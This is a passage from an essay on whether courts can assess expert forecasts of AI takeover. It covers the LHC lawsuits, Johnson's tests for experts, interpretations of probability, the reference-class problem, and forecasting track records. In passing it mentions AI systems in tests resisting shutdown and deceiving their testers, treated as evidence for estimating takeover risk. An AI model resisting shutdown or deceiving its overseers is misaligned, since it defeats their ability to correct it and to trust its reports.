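Faigman and colleagues complain that courts sometimes limit experts to general findings (framework evidence) and sometimes let them draw conclusions about the individual (diagnostic evidence), and rarely explain why. They argue that the usual criteria, including error rates, should often apply differently to the two kinds of evidence. In the violence cases, the Ontario figures are framework evidence with a measured rate, while Grigson and Coons offered diagnostic evidence without a framework that supported it. An expert could give jurors the 35% figure and let them decide, after hearing both sides, how closely the defendant resembles the Ontario men.

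### Suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes beams of subatomic particles together in a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. CERN, the European laboratory that built it, was about to switch it on. The plaintiffs said it might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. It could start a reaction that turned the planet into a lump of "strange" matter, create a tiny black hole into which the Earth would fall, or produce a magnetic monopole, a particle that would set off another runaway reaction.

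The plaintiffs needed an American law that CERN's project might have broken, and they chose the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. Even a complete victory would therefore have brought only a delay and a report, not a ruling that the collider was too dangerous.

On September 26, 2008, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* for lack of jurisdiction. Judge Helen Gillmor concluded that the Large Hadron Collider was not a major federal action because the United States had contributed too little of its funding and had too little control over it. American agencies had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Earlier courts had found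 that shares of 10% and 6% were too small to make a project federal.

The government had filed CERN's safety review, which found no basis for concern, and Gillmor accepted a brief from three physicists, Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson. But she did not have to decide who was right about the science. She wrote that the suit reflected "disagreement among scientists", that the debate mattered to more than just physicists, and that Congress had not passed the environmental law so that it could be held in federal court.

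The government had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake a person needs to sue. According to Tan, an editor at the law review MTTLR, the government argued that Sancho had no injury personal to him, because the collider could hurt him only by destroying the whole world. Gillmor did not rule on standing, but the Ninth Circuit did in 2010, and Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the short ruling. The judges held that Wagner needed to show a "credible threat of harm" and that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough. They added that no order could have stopped the collider anyway, because CERN was not a party to the case.

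The appeals judges used "credible" and "speculative", which are words about probability, without discussing any of the physics. Perhaps they thought the claim was too far-fetched to need that discussion. They could also be brief because their point about CERN was enough to decide the case.

Plaintiffs in Europe did no better, as the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). A Swiss court dismissed one suit because treaties give CERN immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order by e-mail, without giving reasons. German plaintiffs had no success in the lower courts and were appealing to the Constitutional Court when Johnson wrote. Cuniberti points out in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (2008) that even the Hawaii ruling concerned only the limited powers of federal courts, and that the plaintiffs had not argued any other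 basis for jurisdiction.

The collider suits are weak evidence of how judges view predictions of catastrophe. They show that a plaintiff needs a defendant under the court's jurisdiction and a law that the project breaks. Somebody who sued an American AI company over the risk of takeover would meet the first requirement, but in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, would still have to show that the risk was more than a "speculative fear".

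### Can a court act on a risk alone?

American judges sometimes stop an activity because of what it might cause. The closest precedent Johnson found was a 1946 dispute between a Kentucky railway and a coal company. The company was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above the tracks, and experts were evenly split on whether this was dangerous. The trial judge refused to intervene because a slide would have to come at exactly the wrong moment to kill anyone. The appeals court accepted that the odds might be against a disaster but reversed him, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

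Taken literally, that sentence would require closing the railway as well as the mine, since every train carries some risk to life. The judges also had an advantage over Gillmor because mines had collapsed and hillsides had slipped before, so anyone could understand how the disaster would happen, even without a rate for this mountain.

Some courts have accepted numerical estimates of the risk of a one-off disaster. In 1997 opponents of the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop its launch because an accident might cause cancers. The judge refused, relying on estimated costs and probabilities. Cassini launched safely, but that could hardly confirm that the probability of failure was small, just as a year without an AI takeover could hardly confirm a forecaster's 1% estimate for that year.

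### Johnson's tests for experts without an error rate

Johnson also applied the Daubert factors to the collider experts and found that they did not work. Nobody could confirm the critics' theories without destroying "the court, the parties, and the planet", and years of safe running would not prove that the collider would remain safe. General acceptance favoured CERN, but it came from the same community whose judgement the plaintiffs disputed. He did not discuss the error rate.

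His alternative is to examine the people who made the safety assessment and the way they made it. He has developed the idea over three papers, the fullest being Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*. He asks a judge to consider five possible sources of failure:

- Theory: whether the science behind the assessment is new or changing quickly.
- Workmanship: how novel and complex the calculations are, and how many layers of assumption they involve.
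- Credulity and neglect: whether the scientists' working culture makes them slow to notice danger.
- Independence: whether the assessors have a stake in the result.
- Fraud: whether anyone might have lied or faked results.

This resembles the implicit error rate analysis that Meixner and Seidman Diamond found in judges' opinions, but adds a checklist. A judge can ask who paid an expert without knowing any physics.

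CERN's record on the collider is poor. All five members of its safety group came from its own theory division. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017), one of the two physicists who wrote the main supporting paper worked at CERN and the other was due to visit. A CERN theorist who had worked on a safety report later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. CERN's engineers and their partners also made more ordinary mistakes. In 2007 a magnet exploded in a test because of an error in balancing forces that four engineering reviews had missed.

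Johnson gives the most weight to changes in the safety argument. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 two teams had shown that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate. When a respected theorist questioned that theory, CERN commissioned a different argument in time for the 2008 launch.

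Revision alone is a poor sign of unreliability, because good scientists also change their arguments when somebody finds a fault. A judge should worry here because the reasons changed several times while the conclusion never did. It would be better to ask whether an expert's forecast has ever moved against the expert's interests or earlier views than whether the expert has revised it. That question applies equally to someone who has predicted disaster for years on changing grounds.

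Johnson also suggests comparing what experts say about their own work with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall called the black hole risk "essentially nonexistent", but in writing about the financial crisis she warned that experts overlook unlikely events and have conflicts of interest. The same comparison would have embarrassed OpenAI in Musk v. Altman, where its lawyers called Russell's views alarmist although its chief executive had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. This method can reveal inconsistency, but not which of the two opinions is wrong.

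Scientists and the public may also disagree about what risk is acceptable. Before an earlier collider started up on Long Island, four physicists used a model that gave an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, and they said this left "a comfortable margin of error". American regulators often set the limit of acceptable risk between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of killing one person. The physicists had other reasons for dismissing the scenario, so they probably thought the real risk was far lower. Still, Johnson is right that people whose careers depend on an experiment should not be the only ones to decide how much risk it may carry.

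The main weakness of his tests is that nobody has checked them against outcomes. He illustrates the danger of a bad working culture with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, where NASA's managers disregarded engineers' warnings. But he chose those cases because they ended in disaster. To learn whether his factors predict failure, someone would have to score many past safety assessments without knowing how the projects turned out, then compare the scores with the outcomes. Until then, the checklist's error rate is unknown, as is that of the experts it is used to assess.

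Johnson's factors also seem likely to count against too many projects. He wants both plaintiffs and defendants to be able to win, but frontier research nearly always involves new theory, complicated models and experts with careers at stake. The collider scored badly on most of his factors and has since run for years, at higher energies from 2015, with no disaster. That doesn't prove CERN's argument was sound, but it suggests that a poor score is a reason to ask for an independent review and not enough on its own to stop a project, because doubts about the people who call something safe are not evidence that it is dangerous.

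### Where a forecast of AI takeover fits

A forecast of AI takeover is more like a collider warning than a prediction of violence. There is no group of past cases like the 618 men in Ontario. The harm would fall on everyone, so a plaintiff would struggle to show an injury particular to them. Many of the people who understand the technology best work for the companies that build it or are known for warning about it. Johnson's questions about interests and culture apply to both groups.

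Physicists could argue that CERN's collisions were safe because cosmic rays had already caused somewhat similar collisions with the Earth and other bodies, and those bodies were still there. Nobody has a comparable record of advanced AI systems, so AI forecasters can't make the same kind of argument.

Still, a takeover is like violence in that it would come about through behaviour, in this case the behaviour of AI systems, which researchers can observe. They can count how often a system in a test resists being shut down, much as the makers of the Ontario instrument counted offences. A witness could offer such counts as what Faigman and colleagues call framework evidence. The claim that there is a 10% chance of takeover by 2100 would be closer to diagnostic evidence, and the counts could not support it alone, because no one has seen any of those systems go on to take over. Gonzalez Rogers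 drew a roughly similar line when she let Russell describe AI's risks in general but excluded the probabilities of extinction.

The criticism of Coons does not apply well to the AI forecaster either. The Texas court could fault him for ignoring existing prison records, but there are no records of AI takeovers. A judge who excluded a forecaster for lacking such records would also have to exclude the AI company's expert if that expert testified that the chance of takeover was negligible.

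## Can an event that happens only once have an error rate?

A single event cannot have an error rate, because a rate is a share of many answers, but the method behind a forecast can have one if somebody has used it on other questions and checked the answers. Defenders of one-off forecasts usually say this, and they are right. They still have to show which other questions count and what the probability of a single event means. Philosophers disagree about both, and the meaning comes first because it determines what would count as a mistake.

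### What a 10% chance of one event could mean

On the strictest view, the probability of a single event means nothing. Von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, limited the theory of probability to "mass phenomena and repetitive events", such as games of chance or the traits of a large population. In his best-known example, an insurer can say what share of insured men aged 41 die within a year, but "probability of death" is meaningless for any one of them. On this view, the 35% from the Ontario scoring sheet describes 116 men and does not apply to the next one. The view also implies that a 10% chance of AI takeover cannot be wrong, because there is no group for it to describe.

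Hans Reichenbach also defined probability as frequency, but he thought people needed some way to act on single cases. He proposed that they find the narrowest class that contains the case and has reliable statistics, then act as if the frequency in that class were the probability of the case. A forecaster can then go wrong by miscounting, or by using a broad class when reliable statistics exist for a narrower one.

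Reichenbach's rule works badly for anything new. The narrowest class with reliable statistics that includes advanced AI might be "new technologies", in which the frequency of AI takeover is zero. A physicist applying the same rule in 1944 would have concluded that a single bomb had no chance of destroying a city.

Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability is a propensity, meaning a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, whether or not anyone repeats the trial. He imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, interrupted by two or three throws of a fair die. Sixes come up about a quarter of the time in the whole series, but the chance of a six on each fair throw is still one in six because of how the fair die is made.

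On Popper's view, a takeover forecast can be compared with a true probability. If the world as it stands has a 2% propensity to end in AI takeover, a forecast of 10% is eight percentage points too high. But by this standard, a forecaster who did everything right can still be wrong. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the real odds were either 0 or 100%, and that the 2% reflected uncertainty in the measurements. Better measurements later ruled out the impact. The astronomers' figure was therefore never the asteroid's propensity, although it was the best estimate available.

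Propensities also run only from causes to effects, but forecasters often reason from effects to causes. Someone who sees an AI system deceive its testers may infer that it probably has goals its makers did not intend, yet it makes little sense to say that the deception had a tendency to have been caused by those goals. This difficulty is known as Humphreys' problem. *The propensity theory* (2007), a paper in *Synthese*, treats it and the choice of reference class as the theory's two problems and offers a solution to both.

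Frank Ramsey in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti a few years later, treated a probability as a degree of belief, shown by the bets a person would accept. Someone who gives AI takeover a 10% chance should think 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. The prices also have to be consistent with each other. A person who gave takeover 10% and no takeover 95% would pay $1.05 for two tickets, exactly one of which would pay a dollar, and would lose five cents whatever happened.

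P(doom), the popular shorthand for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, is a degree of belief. There is no standard method for calculating it, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and people differ on whether "doom" means extinction, a permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation.

De Finetti, who wrote that "probability does not exist", thought a set of probabilities could be mistaken only by being inconsistent. By that test, a person who says 10% and a person who says 0.4% are equally free of error if each is consistent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the common inference that, because Hinton's and LeCun's assessments differ so wildly, at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This follows if there is a correct probability, fixed by a propensity or by the evidence both men share, but not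 if each is only reporting how confident he feels. People who cite these figures in a dispute seem to assume that one figure can be better than another, so they need a test beyond consistency.

### The reference-class problem

One event belongs to many classes, and the frequency can differ between them. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a version of a puzzle from 1977. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten of them paid. Alfred attended, so there is a 99% chance that he did not pay. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten scouts at the rodeo paid, so the chance becomes 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians paid, so the chance becomes 33%. There is no separate figure for Canadian scouts, because Alfred is the only one.

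(The numbers settle the case by accident. If only ten people paid, and they include nine scouts and two Canadians, then someone who paid is both. That has to be Alfred.)

Information about cases that belong to both reference classes will often show which class to use, so Reichenbach advised people stuck between two classes to gather more of it. For AI takeover, nobody knows where to find such information.

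Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that is meant to guide people. On the propensity account, a set-up has different propensities under different descriptions. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid the problem by asking only for consistency, but then they cannot advise anyone on how confident to be. If they add that beliefs should follow the evidence, they have to say which evidence, and so must choose a class again. Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. Alfred has one probability of not paying given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and no further fact makes one of them *the* probability. Hájek accepted that people still have to decide which one to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, reaches a similar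 conclusion about medicine, where treating a patient's risk as the doctor's degree of belief does not settle what the doctor should base that belief on.

The choice of reference class makes a large difference for AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used several classes to estimate what share of the resources that humans now control AGI should be expected to gain. The answers ranged from 5% to 60%, a twelvefold difference that came only from changing the class. Freitas Groff describes the work as a rough, non-academic exercise with many subjective judgement calls, so the figures themselves deserve little weight.

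Lawyers faced the same problem in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. He had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. Nobody had weighed the earlier loads, so the government relied on records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked in 2001 why those smugglers were the right comparison. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors presumably import very little heroin. The appeals court eventually refused to count the earlier trips because the government had no evidence specific to him.

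Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo pointed out in 2007 that any event belongs to countless classes, from very broad ones down to the class that contains only the event itself, in which the frequency is 0 or 1. They concluded that mathematical models can't capture the value of evidence in a trial, and that jurors do better to compare the explanations each side offers. This approach suits a dispute over AI takeover fairly well, since jurors could compare accounts of why AI systems would or would not seek control, but it would not give them a number.

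Edward Cheng replied in 2009 that a court only has to choose between the reference classes that the two sides propose, not find the ideal one. Statisticians already have methods for this, which weigh how well a model fits the data against how complex it is. With enough records, a judge could learn whether the size of a smuggler's load depends on the airport, the year or the smuggler's job. But Cheng's method needs data on outcomes, so it can't show whether "new technologies" or "more capable species" is the better guide to AI takeover, because there have been no AI takeovers.

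The problem is easier when a method makes many predictions. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that predict which patients will return to hospital. Both fit the data, but they disagree about many patients. Researchers can look up what happened to those patients as a group, find that at least one model is wrong about them, and correct it. Roth and Tolbert stress that this does not help with a prediction about one individual. Two forecasters who put the probability of AI takeover at 10% and 0.4% disagree about a single case, and there are no records to look up.

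### One forecast, many methods

Ramsey thought degrees of belief should be more than consistent. He imagined someone who always judges yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, and said that person's confidence in each judgment should ideally match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. He was assessing the habit behind the belief, and a habit can have a success rate even if each toadstool is different.

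A forecaster could make the same reply to a judge. Blackmun wrote of the error rate of a "technique", and Ulery and colleagues measured error rates across many pairs of prints. Every crime-scene print is unique, yet courts still accept an error rate measured on other prints. If a forecaster's method has often been right elsewhere, the uniqueness of AI takeover is not in itself an objection to using it.

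But this assumes that a forecast comes from one identifiable method. In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman attacked a similar assumption in reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and concludes that there is a maple nearby. The process that produced his belief could be described as using his eyes, looking through glass, recognising a tree by its leaves, or forming a belief in the afternoon. Each type of process has its own reliability, and Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to say which type matters. This is known as the generality problem.

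Suppose an AI researcher gives AI takeover a 10% chance by estimating the probabilities of several steps and multiplying them. The method could be described as asking this researcher, asking AI researchers in general, multiplying estimated probabilities, or predicting technology decades ahead, and its error rate could depend on the description. The researcher may have an excellent record on questions about the coming year, while predictions about technology decades ahead may mostly fail. In a trial, each side would choose the description that helped its case.

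Good calibration does not remove the difficulty. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within groups does not guarantee that a risk score means the same thing for everyone, since each person belongs to many groups. Questions also belong to many groups, so a forecaster may be well calibrated over a thousand questions but badly calibrated on the fifty that concern AI, or on all the events they gave less than a 5% chance.

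Some descriptions also give an error rate that could only have come out one way. Anyone who checks predictions of human extinction after their dates have passed will find that all of them were wrong, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would have survived a correct one to count it. An opposing lawyer could still cite the many failed predictions and say that predictions of extinction have an error rate of 100%.

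No rule picks the right description of a forecaster's method, but a court can limit the choice. It could require the forecaster to describe the method before anyone looks up its record, much as PCAST wanted researchers to fix their analysis in advance. The description should be narrow enough to fit what the forecaster did and broad enough to cover answers that someone has checked. The court could then try several reasonable descriptions. If the method does badly under all of them, the court need not decide which is correct. The generality problem causes trouble only when the record looks good under one reasonable description and bad under another, which may well be usual for forecasts about AI.

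### What one outcome can show

Suppose Ann gives AI takeover by 2100 a 10% chance, and Ben gives it 0.4%. (In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people selected for accuracy in earlier contests, gave a median probability of about 0.4% to human extinction from AI by 2100.) The usual way to compare their forecasts is by the probability each person gave to the outcome that occurred.

Ann gave a takeover a 10% chance and Ben gave it 0.4%. If a takeover happens, the outcome favours Ann's forecast by 0.10/0.004, or 25 to 1. If there is no takeover, which Ben had given 99.6% and Ann 90%, the outcome favours Ben's forecast by 0.996/0.90, or about 1.1 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right would be 96% confident in Ann's after a takeover, but only about 53% confident in Ben's after decades without one. It would take 32 unrelated questions like this, all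 ending without the event, to favour Ben as strongly as one takeover would favour Ann.

Neither outcome refutes Ann's or Ben's forecast, because each of them gave both outcomes some chance. Strictly, one outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100%. In practice, most people would also abandon a forecast of one in a billion if the event happened. So a single outcome can discredit an extreme forecast, but not one of 10% or 30%.

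Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), mainly objects that no outcome could show such a forecast to be wrong. If someone's P(doom) is 30%, both a good future and a catastrophe are consistent with it. The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, but that forecast is useful because people can check the forecaster's calibration on other days. The essay acknowledges this, and says that calibration belongs to a forecaster's whole policy and not to any one estimate. Its objection is therefore that P(doom) has no set of similar questions to check against, which is the reference-class problem again.

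Forecasts of extinction have the additional problem that nobody would be left to score them if it happened. If Ann and Ben were forecasting extinction, nobody could record the 25 to 1 in Ann's favour. People could only ever score survival, which slightly favours Ben, so the lower forecast will always do better in the records, whatever the risk was. Forecasts of takeover have this problem to a slightly lesser degree because people might live through a takeover.

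A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If Ann's 10% persuades governments to take precautions that work, her forecast will look like a false alarm. She and Ben may also have been forecasting different things. Ann might mean the chance of extinction if companies carry on as they are, and Ben the chance after allowing for how people would respond. In that case they don't necessarily disagree, and comparing their scores would be a mistake. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a single figure for extinction can be informative if its source makes clear the period it covers, how it assumes people will use AI, what evidence supports it and what counts as extinction.

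### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise many of these difficulties in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote for governments, but they ask for something close to what a judge would. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence. They know of three ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

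Forecasters can estimate the probability of a one-off event inductively by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect and that some fit better than others. An insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for business. Political events are harder to estimate this way, and human extinction from AI is far harder. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons provides evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

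The deductive way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a trusted model of how the event would happen. This works for asteroids, partly because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help scientists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some people have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor call those assumptions much shakier than the asteroid ones, and the estimates do not address loss of control.

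The subjective way is to rely on the forecaster's judgement. A sceptic might accept an unexplained number from someone with a strong track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could justify this one. Being good at predicting elections does not make someone credible on alien landings. They also argue that track records are almost useless for detecting forecasters who exaggerate rare risks.

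They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is better, but a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G requires about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, it requires about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks.

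They say they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. Their objection is empirical and could in theory stop applying. It also applies only to public policy, where they think a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people could not reject.

### Replies and later exchanges

In a reply, a product manager at Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions, points out that everyone makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they describe the risk as possibly "negligible". People read such words very differently, and a number at least tells others what the speaker means. The product manager adds that other serious risks, such as a war turning nuclear, also have no clear reference class, and governments have to think about them anyway.

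The main example in the reply is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On December 15, 2021, when a magazine was reporting that Moscow probably would not attack, the Metaculus forecast was 34%. It had reached 45% by January 28 and rose to 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. The rising forecast shows that a group of forecasters can follow events usefully, but the invasion is only one outcome, and it favours a forecast of 70% over one of 35% by just 2 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasting skill is measurable for geopolitical questions, so the example does not count against their point about extinction.

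The reply is stronger on what people can learn along the way. If somebody is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, that is a reason to discount their opinion on where it is going. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they approve of forecasting AI milestones. The two sides disagree about whether skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting catastrophe, and neither has measured it.

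The following year, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They also called catastrophic misalignment (AI systems causing disaster by pursuing goals that people did not intend) a "speculative" risk, meaning that people don't know whether the true risk is zero but might find out through further research. This is hard to reconcile with their 2024 essay, where they said little evidence could change anyone's mind. If research can show whether the risk is zero, it can also give forecasters better reasons for their numbers.

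In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They discuss the burden of proof and make no new argument about probability. They say that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated ones, and they prefer measures that help society withstand attacks whatever their source.

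The wide spread of estimates, one of the usual reasons for dismissing them, has turned out to be easy to narrow. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10% to a survey question about extinction or similar disempowerment, with the middle 90% of answers running from 3.5% to 15.8%. Human AI researchers' answers to the same question had ranged from 0 to 100%. The models probably agree because they learned from much the same text, so their agreement is no evidence that 10% is accurate. The width of the range therefore does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's objection either way.

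### Which premises hold

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can find a frequency for extinction caused by AI by counting cases, and that nobody has a theory for calculating it. They go too far in saying that the proposed comparisons tell us nothing. Freitas Groff's range of 5% to 60% is a poor basis for a number, but anyone certain that AI could never gain control would have to explain why every one of those comparisons is misleading.

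Their three routes also leave out mixed approaches. Their asteroid example combines counting with physics, and a forecaster could likewise split AI takeover into steps and use different evidence for each. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues for one such split in a comment on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. She says it helps to assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then list the ways people might be saved, because this divides up the possibilities better and gives more justified probabilities. The forecaster would still need evidence for each step and could overlook one, but the lack of a frequency for the whole event would not be decisive.

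The scoring argument is weaker than it looks. Telling F and G apart takes so many forecasts partly because they answer different questions, so luck in which events happen outweighs the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough under the logarithmic score, and about a thousand if all the events had true probabilities below 1%. Gross exaggeration would take fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, an outcome with less than a 1% chance if the forecasts were right. Collecting hundreds of rare-event questions is hard but possible. It is harder to show that they resemble AI takeover closely enough for the result to carry over.

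Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that forecasters have an incentive to give high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while an overestimate receives only a small one. This incentive can't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say elsewhere that extinction forecasts are impossible to evaluate. If forecasters do overestimate the risk, a more likely reason, which they also give, is that people worried about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

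Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion needs a further premise, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody knows that it is small. Yet they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a prediction about a one-off event, with no reference class or error rate behind it. They also remark in passing that a P(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.015%. They have no better method for choosing that figure than their opponents have for choosing 10%.

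They defend the asymmetry by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates. That is a reasonable principle for a liberal government, though people who think the danger is real will answer that being exposed to it without consent restricts their freedom too. The principle fits a courtroom better, because Rule 702 puts the burden on whoever offers the expert, and a judge who finds that a probability lacks support can keep it from the jury. A government that ignores the same probability still has to decide how much risk to accept, and its decision will imply some view of how large the risk is.

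## Can a forecaster's record on other questions stand in for an error rate?

A forecaster's record on questions with known answers is the closest thing to an error rate available for a forecast of AI takeover. But most records cover questions about the next year or two, and events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. To support a takeover forecast, accuracy on those questions would have to carry over to a date decades away and to an event whose chance might be 1% or less, and there is little evidence that it does. In the largest test so far, the more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk.

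### The Brier score

The usual measure of a record is the Brier score, or average squared gap, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of resolved questions, meaning questions whose answers are now known. The forecaster gave question $i$ the probability $f_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments count the gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score.)

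In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score into three parts. Put the questions into groups according to the probability the forecaster gave. Group $k$ has $n_k$ questions with the forecast $f_k$, and the event happened in a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them. Across all the questions, the share is $\bar{o}$. Then

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

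The first part is the calibration error, which is zero if the stated probabilities match the frequencies. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

Suppose Ann answers ten questions. She gives five events a 20% chance, and one of them happens. She gives the other five an 80% chance, and three happen. Four of the ten events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Her 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but her 80% forecasts were 20 points too high, which adds 0.02. She partly separated the events that happened from those that didn't, which subtracts 0.04. Her Brier score is therefore 0.22.

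If Ben had said 40% every time, he would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.24 without distinguishing the more likely events from the less likely ones. So good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows much about the subject.

The uncertainty part matters most for rare events. If only 1% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 0% every time scores 0.01, which looks much better than Ann's 0.22. A lawyer who presented such a score without describing the questions would mislead the jury. Brier scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions.

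### What the tournaments established

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the systematic study of forecasters. In the 1980s he noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts reached about five years ahead.

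More encouraging results came from a four-year competition that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the project won easily, even against intelligence analysts, partly by putting the top 2% of its volunteers, the first superforecasters, into teams. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the Brier score of superforecasters' combined forecasts as 0.146, a quarter lower than the 0.195 of regular forecasters.

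Tetlock and Mellers chose superforecasters by their scores, so some of them could have been lucky. But about 70% kept the status from one year to the next, which means most of their advantage was skill. The tournaments established that some people forecast better than others, that the skill lasts, and that researchers can find these people by keeping score.

They established this only for questions with unambiguous answers, mostly about politics and economics, nearly all of which resolved within about a year. In a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events from non-events as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but a forecast about the year 2100 looks about 27,000 days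 ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked superforecasters about much more distant events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

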